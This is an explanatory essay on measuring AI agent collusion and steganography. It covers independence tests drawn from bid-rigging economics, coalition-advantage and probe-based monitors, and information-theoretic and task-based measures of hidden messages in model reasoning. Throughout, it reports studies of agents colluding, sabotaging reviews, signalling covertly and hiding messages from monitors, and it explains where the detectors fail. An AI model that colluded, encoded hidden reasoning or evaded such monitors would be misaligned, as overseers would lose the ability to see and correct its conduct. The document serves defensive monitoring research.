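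Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a decision-maker's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, so that the decision-maker always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The decision-maker must be able to compare any two gambles (*completeness*), and the comparisons must never run in a circle (*transitivity*). Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles must not change which one is preferred (*independence*), and no outcome can be so good or bad that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else (*continuity*). If a developer's judgements about harm meet these conditions, a single severity scale exists.

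Leaving pairs unranked can also let a series of acceptable changes make a failure worse. Suppose an agent is prone to failure A, (9, 2, 1), and an engineer proposes a change that would turn it into B, (3, 3, 8). Neither is worse on every dimension, so the developer has no objection. A later change turns B into (9, 3, 1), and the developer accepts it for the same reason. The agent's failure is now as damaging and as visible as it was originally, but harder to reverse. A single scale would have prevented this, but the example doesn't prove that one is necessary, because a rule against accepting anything worse than an option already given up would have prevented it too.

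Completeness is the condition most open to doubt. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped it and kept versions of the others. He showed that, for gambles over a finite number of outcomes, there is still a utility function that gives a higher number to the gamble the decision-maker prefers. But a higher number doesn't imply a preference, because the two gambles may be incomparable.

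Both sets of weights rate B as more severe than C, as any sensible scale must, but they disagree about whether A or B is more severe, which can't be determined from the scores alone. A developer can use either set to choose between options and, if the weights are positive, will never pick one that is worse than another on every dimension. But it would be a mistake to report that testing found B to be worse than A, because that ranking depends on the choice of weights.

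An evaluator can often rank more failures by using a range of weights and ranking two failures only when their order is the same under every weighting in the range. Comparing each dimension separately leaves even A and C unranked, because A scores 1 on concealment and C scores 2. But if irreversibility and concealment have equal weights, A is worse than C whenever damage gets more than about 7% of the total weight, and few people would give it less. If reasonable weights for damage run from 30% to 60%, the order of A and B still depends on the weight chosen, and the evaluator can report that.

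### How developers grade severity now

Existing guidance allows a risk to be described with several numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that established standards allow verbal as well as numerical measures and don't require a single value. It also warns that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers choose among several formats, including a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid of probability against impact, and a range of probabilities paired with a range of losses in euros. The grid and the paired ranges separate likelihood from severity, but they still put severity on one scale.

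Combining different risks is harder. One method is a weighted sum. Another, which engineers call "globally at least equivalent", accepts an added risk if the developer has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Both require deciding how much of one harm is equivalent to a given amount of another. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI risks include financial losses from cyberattacks, physical injury, loss of public trust and discrimination, which may seem impossible to compare. Under their safety frameworks, developers tend to judge each risk separately, and the frameworks often don't state how to combine them. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

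Such a rule would avoid the exchange rates. With a limit of 7 on each dimension, A fails on damage, B fails on concealment, and C passes. But a failure scoring (6, 6, 6) would also pass, although its average is higher than B's under both sets of weights. Limits seem best suited to harms that nobody would accept in exchange for a benefit elsewhere. Where moderate harms add up, a weighted sum is probably better. Legislators face the same choice when they write a severity threshold into law.

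Evaluators don't have to choose weights or limits before they measure. If they record a separate score for each dimension, anyone with those scores can apply the weights or limits they prefer. An equal-weight average of 4.7 could come from (3, 3, 8) or (5, 5, 4), and the average alone doesn't show which. Anthropic's Petri already records its ratings separately, so the practice is feasible at scale, although evaluators need to check the judge's accuracy on each dimension.

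A developer who sees the scores before choosing the weights can look for weights that make the model acceptable. In the opening example, a developer with an easy fix for B and none for A could choose equal weights and declare the worst problem solved. Developers can guard against this by publishing the weights or limits before the test and the full set of scores after it.

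## How can covert coordination between agents be measured?

Suppose a company has two AI agents review every patch (a change to its software), and a flawed patch goes live only if both approve it. The company tests the agents on 1,000 patches with known flaws, and each agent wrongly approves 100 of them. These error rates of 10% don't show whether the agents are working together, but the overlap between their errors might. If they err independently, the number of flawed patches that both approve should be about

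$$1{,}000\times0.1\times0.1=10.$$

If they have agreed on which patches to let through, it could be as high as 100, with the same individual rates.

An overlap of 20 can arise without coordination if both agents find the same patches hard to judge. Suppose half of the patches are hard, and all the errors fall in that half. Each agent then approves 20% of 500 patches, so the expected overlap is 500 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 20. The same overlap would look suspicious if every patch were equally hard, because chance alone typically moves the count by only about three in either direction. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to find the same patches hard.

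Coordination on a small scale can produce nearly the same count. If all the patches were equally hard, and the agents agreed to approve ten particular ones and made their other 90 errors independently, the expected overlap would be about 18. The evaluator therefore has to test for *conditional independence*,

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B \mid z)=\Pr(A\mid z)\times\Pr(B\mid z),$$

where A and B are the two agents' errors and z stands for everything that could innocently affect both, such as the difficulty of the patch.

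### Testing bids for collusion

The standard test for bid rigging is a test of conditional independence, which looks for correlation between the unexplained parts of firms' bids. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied contracts for seal coating roads in Minnesota and the Dakotas. They predicted each firm's bid from its distance to the site, its workload, its experience in the state and the position of its rivals. They then applied this test and one other to the unexplained parts of the bids.

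The other test was for *exchangeability*, which means that bids should depend on the firms' costs and not on their identities. If two firms swapped distances and workloads, their bids should swap too. A similar test for reviewing agents would check whether a reviewer approves a particular agent's flawed patches more readily than equally flawed patches from other agents.

Of the 23 pairs of firms with enough auctions in common, four failed the correlation test at the 5% level and one failed the exchangeability test. Chance alone would produce about one failure per test. Three of the five pairs had rarely bid against each other, so Bajari and Ye focused on the other two. In one of these, the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions, which is very unlikely to have occurred by chance. When one firm bid unusually high, the other tended to bid low, as they might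 if they were taking turns to submit phony bids.

Even so, Bajari and Ye call these pairs only a "candidate set of cartels". They used industry experts' views of plausible profit margins to compare competition with collusion by either pair, and found that competition was by far the most probable explanation. Collusion would have implied much higher margins than the experts thought plausible.

Honest firms can also fail the test if the analysis omits a variable that affects their costs. Bajari and Ye's first analysis left out firms' experience in the state, and many more pairs of firms failed. Contractors who heard about the pattern immediately suggested the missing variable. In the patch example, omitting difficulty could likewise make honest agents fail, and an evaluator may have no industry expert to point out the omission.

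Passing the tests doesn't prove honesty either. If every firm multiplied its competitive bid by 1.1, the cartel would pass both tests while charging 10% too much. Later work on auctions looks for choices that make no sense for a firm acting alone. A competitive firm that raises its bids by 1% should expect to lose at least 1% of its wins, or it would have raised them already. *Missing Bids* reports data in which winning bids were so far below the others that firms could have raised them at almost no risk. This approach bounds how much of the bidding was uncompetitive, with weaker assumptions about what each firm knew. The equivalent for AI agents would be an action that sacrifices an agent's own task for no reason found in its record.

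### When pairs look independent

The Ticino road cartel is an unusually good check on these tests because investigators know that all the firms took part. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, applied Bajari and Ye's tests to 133 pairs of its members. The conditional independence test flagged only 11% of the pairs, and the exchangeability test flagged 32%. After the cartel collapsed, the conditional independence test flagged slightly more pairs, 15%.

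One reason was that each pair's behaviour depended on a third firm. Two of the firms bid on 62 of the same contracts, and the unexplained parts of their bids had a correlation of only −0.06 because two opposite patterns cancelled out. On the 12 contracts that one of them won, the correlation was −0.89, because the other had bid high to protect it. On the other 50, both were covering for someone else, and the correlation was +0.35.

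When Imhof kept only the contracts that one member of the pair had won, 69% of the pairs he could test failed. Part of that improvement may be an artefact of the selection. The winner is by definition the lowest bidder, so keeping only these contracts lowers the correlation even among honest firms.

In the worst case, no pair shows any sign of coordination. Suppose three agents each vote yes or no. The first two vote at random, and the third votes yes only when the other two disagree:

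| First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is equally likely, so every agent votes yes half the time and any two agree half the time, as they would if the votes were independent coin tosses. But anyone who sees two of the votes can predict the third with certainty. An evaluator who checked only pairs of agents would miss this coordination, however much data they had.

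Checking larger groups quickly becomes expensive. Among 20 agents, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The number of groups of two or more is

$$2^{20}-20-1=1{,}048{,}555.$$

Testing each group separately at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than 10,000 false alarms if all the agents were honest. Making each test strict enough to prevent this would also make it much less likely to detect real coordination.

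### Information shared between agents

Correlation measures only one kind of relationship, in which two numbers rise together or move in opposite directions. *Mutual information* captures any kind:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}\Pr(a,b)\log_2\frac{\Pr(a,b)}{\Pr(a)\Pr(b)}.$$

Mutual information is the number of bits that A gives about B, and it is zero when the two are independent. For the two reviewing agents, it is 0.47 bits if they always approve the same flawed patches, and 0.007 bits if they share only the harder half. In the three-vote example, no single vote gives any information about another, but the first two together give one bit about the third. Information that appears only when several parts are combined is called *synergy*.

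In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl measured synergy in groups of language model agents. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups of ten agents tried to reach a target number together. Ordinary groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment on the goal. When instructed to think about what the others might do, the agents also began to complement each other's actions in ways that served the goal. Performance improved only when a group had both synergy and alignment.

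These measures don't require anyone to specify what the agents are coordinating about, which is useful when nobody has described the failure. For the same reason, they can't distinguish collusion from good teamwork, and Riedl was studying coordination that developers would want.

The other limitation is that measuring coordination among many agents takes a lot of data. Riedl notes that some of the paper's measures cover only pairs of agents, so they miss higher-order synergy. Nine agents that each vote yes or no can produce 512 combinations of votes. With 1,000 rounds, each combination comes up about twice, so even if all ten agents in a group voted by tossing coins, the votes of nine would appear to carry about 0.4 bits of information about the tenth's vote.

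### Measuring what a coalition gains

Another approach is to measure whether some agents benefit at the expense of the group's task. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where this can be calculated exactly. Agents divide up software tickets, schedule meetings, or route patients and supplies between hospitals. They talk first, then each chooses its actions. A formula gives each agent a reward, and the group's objective is the sum of these rewards.

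The loss to the whole group, its *regret*, is the reward it would have earned with no collusion minus the reward it did earn. Each agent also has a regret of its own, the difference between its best available reward, given what the others chose, and the reward it received. From these, Nakamura and colleagues calculate the *coalition advantage*:

$$\text{advantage}=\text{average regret outside the coalition}-\text{average regret inside it}.$$

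If a coalition's two agents have regrets of 0 and 1 and the four agents outside it have regrets of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the coalition's advantage is the difference in mean regret, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Both numbers are useful because a coalition can profit without visibly damaging the group. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to collude. Coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually gained an advantage while the group's total regret stayed close to normal, so a developer who tracked only total performance would have missed the collusion.

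Their main experiment tested whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it neutrally, and left the rest of the task unchanged. They ran this on 19 models, with and without the channel, and had a judge model rate the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Effect of adding the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
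|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating of the conversations | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The channel reliably changed what the agents wrote but had no reliable effect on their gains. Advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, but nine or ten would be expected to show an increase even if the channel made no difference. In a follow-up with 50 random starting points, GPT-4.1 mini did gain a significant advantage. Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because it scored high in the main experiment, and they call the result exploratory.

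Agents show "collusion on paper" when they plan to collude but don't act on the plan. Agents that were instructed to collude also showed this gap. In one test with Kimi K2, the colluders did little better even when they moved first and could have taken more rewarding tasks. In such cases, an auditor would overestimate the harm by reading only the conversations and miss the attempt by looking only at the outcomes.

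A rise of half a point in the judge's rating is also weak evidence of a plot. On one of the three scales that make up the rating, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one of the paper's examples from a private channel, an agent suggests that the pair avoid choosing the same task. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone could read would help separate the two.

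A more basic limitation of coalition advantage is that the auditor has to know who is in the coalition. Here, the researchers had chosen the pair. An auditor who didn't know would have to compare all 15 possible pairs of the six agents, and the pair with the largest advantage would usually look suspicious by chance. The method also needs an explicit objective and a way to calculate what each agent could have earned instead, and few real deployments have either.

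### Looking inside every agent

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the unknown group. Its framework, HELIOS, uses a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations (the values it computes as it runs). The researchers trained the probe on committees of four agents voting between two options. In half the runs, two agents had secret instructions to steer the vote. The probe learned to give colluders higher scores than honest agents.

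The next step is to combine the scores. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and colluders' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 2. A colluder is about 7.4 times as likely as an honest agent to score 2, and this number is called the *likelihood ratio*. If two particular agents both score 2, and their scores are independent, the ratio for that pair is 7.4², or about 55. When both curves and the group are known, a test based on this ratio catches at least as much collusion as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

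When the group is unknown, each possible group has its own ratio. A monitor can average the ratios over all the groups or take the largest, which is called the *generalised likelihood ratio*. Rose and colleagues derive two simple statistics from the generalised likelihood ratio. *Peak suspicion* is the highest score in the team, and it suits a team in which one colluder stands out. *Deception split* is the average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two, and it suits a team of four with two colluders. For scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, peak suspicion is 2.1 and deception split is 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0.

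Neither choice is best in every case. Take a team of 20 agents with the same bell curve for honest scores, and compare a test of the highest score with a test of the sum. If both have a false-alarm rate of 1%, they catch these shares of colluding teams:

| Colluders | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, each shifted up by 4 | 94% | 30% |
| 15 agents, each shifted up by 1 | 16% | 85% |

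A developer can use the highest score to find a few conspicuous colluders or the sum of the scores to find many faint ones. The same trade-off applies over time, since agents may collude rarely but conspicuously or constantly but faintly. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and they think there probably isn't one. The developer therefore has to guess what the collusion will look like or run several tests and accept more false alarms.

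### How well the probes worked

Rose and colleagues tested five ways of combining the agents' activations on NARCBench, a benchmark they built for this purpose. One part has six kinds of unfamiliar task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. Another is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The probes had seen only the committee votes. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst of the five methods on each model:

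| Model | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst | Other tasks, best | Other tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The blackjack result is impressive because reading the conversations was far less effective. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts and examples of collusion from the committee task, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs. But there were only 20 honest runs, so a method that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The best method also varied between models, and a developer would have to choose one before knowing which would work best.

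On the other tasks, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method for Llama caught 38% of the colluding runs. If one team in 1,000 colluded, a developer who monitored 100,000 teams would catch 38 of the 100 colluding ones and raise 999 false alarms. Larger teams made detection harder. With Qwen, deception split's AUROC on these tasks fell from 0.88 for two colluders among four agents to 0.58 for two among eight.

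All of these colluders had instructions to collude, so the probe may partly detect the instructions. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of their scenarios to reduce this risk. They also tried the probes on a task without instructions to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending enough of it to verify, and they sometimes accepted it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and a judge model found that the agents mentioned the coordination in only two of them.

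The five methods had AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.73 on this task. The three that used only the probe's scores did no better than guessing. The two that did better also used the agents' full activations, which suggests that the probe's score captures something specific to instructed collusion. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on five methods and one dataset.

It is also unclear whether these 229 rounds contain collusion. Rose and colleagues say that the agents may just have shown poor judgement. The bug affected both agents, as a hard patch affects both reviewers, and could have led each to give up on checking without any agreement between them. The two mentions could mean that the transcripts omit nearly all the coordination or that there was little coordination to mention. Comparing these agents with agents that couldn't communicate at all would help settle this.

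### What each measurement requires

Tests of joint behaviour need a baseline for how honest agents would act. For the reviewing agents, the evaluator could have the same models judge the same patches with no means of contact. Shared blind spots would then raise the overlap in the baseline too. If isolated agents both approved 20 flawed patches and connected agents both approved 40, the connection would probably explain the difference, although one agent might have honestly convinced the other of a mistaken judgement. Nakamura and colleagues made this kind of comparison by testing agents with and without a private channel, but OpenAI's lock on the research model prevented a similar experiment after the July 2026 incident. The baseline also counts coordination without contact as honest, such as when two copies of a model independently decide to let the same patches through.

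Even with a perfect reference, these tests need many repetitions. Suppose the errors fall in the harder half, and the agents agree to approve ten of those 500 patches. The expected overlap rises from 20 to about 26.5, an increase of less than two standard deviations. With four times as many patches and the same rate of collusion, the increase would be clear. But if the agents agreed on only one patch in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 280,000 flawed patches to see an increase of three standard deviations.

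Repeated interaction can also strengthen a weak detector. Rose and colleagues describe a method that works like betting. The monitor starts with $1 and, at each interaction, stakes everything on a bet that would be fair or unfavourable if the agents were honest. If they are honest, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however often the monitor checks. If collusion made the stake grow by 20% per interaction, it would reach $100 after 26 interactions. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work. The method also depends on knowing which bets are fair, which again requires a good reference for honest behaviour.

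The monitor cannot accumulate evidence across runs if a group coordinates only once. Probes are more promising in that case because they can flag a single run, but they need access to every agent's activations. A company that runs open models has this access, but one that rents agents from several providers does not, and each provider can access only its own agents' activations. Probes must also be trained on examples of collusion, and results so far suggest that instructed collusion is a poor substitute for collusion that agents arrive at themselves.

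## How can encoded messages be measured?

Agents that coordinate usually have to communicate, and a monitor can often read what they write. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly. A more careful group could use *steganography*, which means hiding messages inside routine text to conceal that they exist. Encryption would make the messages unreadable, but a monitor could still see that the agents were exchanging secrets.

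### The prisoners and the warden

The standard model is the *prisoners' problem*, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. A warden reads everything they send each other and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Their letters therefore have to look ordinary to the warden while containing the plan.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Ordinary letters follow one probability distribution, P_C, and letters with a hidden message follow another, P_S. The *divergence* between them is

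$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in *nats* with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, which Cachin uses. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε.

Suppose that half of all ordinary letters open with a long sentence, that 60% of letters with a hidden message do, and that nothing else differs. The divergence is then

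$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.02\text{ nats}.$$

This number limits every possible test of a single letter. Define a detector's advantage as its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is zero for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. By a result known as Pinsker's inequality,

$$\text{advantage}\le\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.02}{2}}=0.1.$$

A warden who flags every letter with a long opening sentence catches 60% of the hidden messages and wrongly flags 50% of the ordinary letters, which is about as well as any test can do. Cachin's bound implies that a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner will miss at least 98% of the hidden messages.

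### Pooling many messages

The divergences of independent letters add up. For 100 letters the total is 2 nats, and the bound on the advantage becomes √(2/2) = 1. No detector can have an advantage above 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. Pooling works in this case, although the bound alone doesn't guarantee it. A batch of 100 ordinary letters contains about 50 long openings, and a batch with hidden messages contains about 60. Flagging every batch with 55 or more long openings catches about 87% of the batches with hidden messages, with a false-alarm rate of about 18%.

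This calculation assumes that Alice hides something in every letter. If she does so in only one letter in 100, the share of long openings rises from 50% to 50.1%, and the warden would need about 2.25 million letters instead of 225 to see a shift of three standard deviations. Pooling letters can therefore expose a channel in constant use, but it is a poor way to find a rare message.

At zero divergence, the text has the same marginal distribution with or without a message, so no test of the text alone can beat chance, however many letters the warden collects. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that such perfectly secure schemes are possible in practice. The message is encoded in how the text relates to a key that the warden doesn't have, much as the collusion in the simulated auctions lay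 in how two bidders' offers moved together.

All of this depends on knowing what ordinary text looks like. Cachin gives the example of prisoners who exchange strings of random bits. An encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so the system would count as perfectly secure, but no warden would let prisoners send such strings. The difficulty is greater for AI models, where developers want to check the *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. Anwar and colleagues argue that this makes the definition circular, because an auditor would have to know which examples contain nothing hidden before describing harmless reasoning statistically.

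### Detectors that read only the text

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 60 detection methods and other countermeasures, along with 23 measures for evaluating hidden-message systems. A good score on one of these measures may be a poor guide to how much protection a detector gives once someone has to choose a threshold.

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, compared rewriting every response with rewriting only those that a detector flagged. They took 104 responses from two small language models and made a version of each with a message hidden in its wording. Automatically rewriting every response prevented full recovery of 103 of the 104 messages. Rewriting only the flagged responses stopped just one message when the detector was set to raise few false alarms. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but also changed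 35 of the 104 clean responses.

The rewriting worked almost perfectly in both cases where it ran. Nearly all of the loss came from the detector, which an evaluation of the rewriter alone would have missed. Dimgba and Williams also warn that a message can fail to arrive whole and still leak useful information, so some of the 103 counted as prevented may have done so.

### Measuring what a message does

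A hidden message is normally meant to be useful to somebody. If the prisoners escape, their escape is evidence of hidden messages that the warden couldn't get from the letters themselves. Anwar and colleagues base a measure on this idea by comparing two readers of the same text. The *Receiver* may know how to decode the text, while the *Sentinel* is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't.

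Both readers attempt a task with known answers, first without the text and then with it. Write U for the best average score a reader can achieve. The information that a reader can use is the improvement,

$$I=U(\text{with the text})-U(\text{without it}),$$

and the *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

$$\Delta=I_{\text{Receiver}}-I_{\text{Sentinel}}.$$

Dividing by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1.

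Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel each predict which of two servers an agent will shut down next. Without the agent's status report, each is right half the time. With it, the Receiver is right 90% of the time and the Sentinel 60%. Their improvements are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75, the fraction of the Receiver's improvement that the Sentinel did not get.

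This calculation doesn't use a model of ordinary text. The gap also includes Cachin's definition as a special case. If the task is to say whether a text hides a message, the odds are even, and the Receiver always knows, then the normalised gap is 1 minus the best possible advantage of any text-only detector. A scheme that limits detectors to an advantage of 0.1 has a gap of 0.9, and a perfectly secure scheme has a gap of 1. The messages that are hardest to find in the text can therefore produce the largest gaps.

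To audit a model's own reasoning, Anwar and colleagues use the model as the Receiver, because a model that encodes its reasoning does so for itself to read. The auditor saves the reasoning, gives it to both the model and a Sentinel, and has each answer immediately, without further reasoning.

### How the gap behaved in experiments

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a model to track a series of coin flips. The first reasoned in ordinary words, the second used two codewords, and the third used a larger set of codewords. The third version's reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 points and the second version's by 37, so with the third as Receiver and the second as Sentinel, the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. With the first version as Sentinel, the gap was 0.92. When Receiver and Sentinel were the same version, the gap was about zero, as expected.

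Another experiment used a model that summarized loan applications and then decided on the loans from the summaries alone. It had been trained to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. An untrained copy could predict the decisions from the summaries just as well, at 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The measure correctly didn't count the unfair tone as a hidden message, because any capable reader could pick it up.

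An alternative test is to paraphrase the text and check whether it still works. Anthropic has used a version of this on its own models. It trains one copy of a base model on another model's reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase of that reasoning, then compares their performance. Anwar and colleagues think either outcome is ambiguous. If the copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have removed a code or lost some of the content.

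They checked this by planting six signals in loan summaries, two in the layout, two in the wording and two in the meaning. A mild paraphrase fully removed only one. A more aggressive paraphrase disrupted the signals in the layout and wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the mild version, according to a judge model's ratings. Neither had much effect on the signals in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve.

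The gap was positive for all six signals, between 27 and 52 points. However, a style can look like a code just because the Sentinel is unfamiliar with it, and this inflated the 52-point gap. The Sentinel had learned from short summaries in list form and did no better than guessing on long, analytical ones. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap fell to about 35 points.

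These experiments show that the gap can measure signals that researchers planted, on tasks chosen to reveal them. They are weaker evidence that it can measure a code that a model developed by itself.

### The task has to match the secret

The result can depend on the choice of task. In another experiment, a simple cipher scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to predict the answers to the problems, because the numbers were enough, but it was large when the task was to tell whether the model had remarked on being tested. An auditor who tried only the first task would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

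A longer list of tasks helps, but Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list, some message has a gap of zero on every task in it and a positive gap on another task. A message may also be useful only alongside a fact that the test leaves out, just as one vote in the earlier three-vote example was uninformative on its own. The gap also doesn't register information that the Receiver uses only after the test has ended. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks that each correspond to a specific threat, in conditions as close to deployment as possible.

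Each reader's best score is also hard to know. If the auditor doesn't bring out the Sentinel's full ability, the measured gap is too large. In the coin experiment, giving the Sentinel more time to reason about the codewords reduced the gap, because it sometimes worked out what they meant. If the Receiver does badly, on purpose or otherwise, the measured gap is too small. Anwar and colleagues think deliberate underperformance would be harder here than in most tests, since the Receiver would have to match a Sentinel whose ability it doesn't know.

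The gap can also miss rare encoded messages, because it is an average over many texts. If one text in 1,000 gives the Receiver a 40-point advantage and the rest give none, the average gap is 0.04 points, which no test of ordinary size would detect. An auditor could instead calculate a gap for each suspicious text, but would first need a way to choose those texts.

### Odd, compressed or encoded?

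A model can produce strange text without encoding a message. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes used words in its chain of thought in ways that made little sense to readers. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether this was harmless or an attempt at encoding, and note that training can leave behind odd language that serves no purpose.

Interventions can separate some of the possibilities. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three. They remove the reasoning, replace it with unrelated reasoning of the same length, or paraphrase it, and each time measure how the probability of the model's original answer changes. In the simplest cases, the results should look like this:

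| What the text is | Remove it | Swap in unrelated text | Paraphrase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation invented after the answer | No change | No change | No change |
| Filler that gives the model time to compute | Answer suffers | No change | No change |
| Reasoning in readable language | Answer suffers | Answer suffers | Little change |
| Reasoning in a code that depends on the wording | Answer suffers | Answer suffers | Answer suffers |

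For paraphrasing, the score is

$$\frac{\ln p_{\text{paraphrased}}-\ln p_{\text{original}}}{-(\ln p_{\text{paraphrased}}+\ln p_{\text{original}})}.$$

If the answer's probability is 0.9 with the original reasoning and 0.3 with the paraphrase, the score is −0.84. A score near zero means the exact wording didn't matter. Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small model to show each fault and report that the three scores could distinguish these versions. But a clumsy paraphrase can also lower the score of honest reasoning, as it did with the loan summaries, so a low score needs a second check.

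Task difficulty also matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test that changes one step in a model's reasoning, cuts off everything after it and makes the model continue. The written steps had little influence on the answer when the task was easy for the model and more when it was hard. Auditors should therefore use problems that the model can't solve without writing anything down, because on easier ones even a real code might appear to have no effect on the answer.

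Shorthand can be hard to distinguish from a code because both can be unreadable to people but useful to a model. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) reports that models could still answer questions, without a secret key, from text compressed so heavily that it no longer read like normal language. Stronger compression often made the models' reasoning longer, which suggests that they needed extra steps to unpack the text.

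The gap is more informative here than a paraphrase. If an equally capable model from another developer gets as much from the text as its author does, the text is probably shorthand. If the gap closes only with a stronger Sentinel or more time, the text may just be hard to read. If the gap stays open with several capable Sentinels, the text is more likely to be encoded. The answer depends on who has to understand the text, since shorthand that every model can read would still leave a large gap for a human reader. None of these tests can establish intent, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap doesn't distinguish information a model hid on purpose from information the Sentinel was too weak to use.

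### Can models reason in hidden text?

Hiding a known message in text is easier for a model than hiding its reasoning, because each hidden step of reasoning has to feed into the next while the visible text continues to make sense. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tests both abilities using prompts alone. It counts text as steganographic only if the presence of a hidden message is also concealed, which excludes visible ciphers, hints in tone and false explanations that contain no secret.

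To measure hidden reasoning, Karpov gave five models from Anthropic and OpenAI problems in arithmetic, equations and mazes. He set the difficulty separately for each model so that the model could solve nearly all the problems by reasoning openly but few by answering immediately. The model then had to solve each problem covertly while answering an unrelated question. An attempt succeeded only if the hidden answer was right, a monitor detected nothing, and the model had failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The test with full stops rules out successes that came only from extra time to compute.

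The success rate was at most 11% for every combination of model and problem type, and zero for most. Overall, the five models did better when they wrote meaningless full stops than when they reasoned covertly. The full stops worked on 211 problems where covert reasoning failed, and the reverse happened on 25.

Hiding known numbers was much easier. Karpov tested this on 34 models in more than 10,000 trials. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, hid 92% of the numbers correctly when the sequence had four digits and 12% when it had 50. It hid sequences of eight single-digit numbers perfectly, and the monitor caught about one in 100 of its single-digit texts. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, at least partly because they refused more often.

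Prompts may fail to bring out an ability that training could create. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, therefore also trained models to do it. They compared hidden messages, hidden reasoning, and *encoded reasoning*, which is illegible but makes no attempt to look innocent. In one experiment, the models learned from worked examples. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right, on a task where guessing gets a third of them:

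| Model | Hidden message | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not learned in 10,000 (39% right) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not learned in 21,000 (52% right) |
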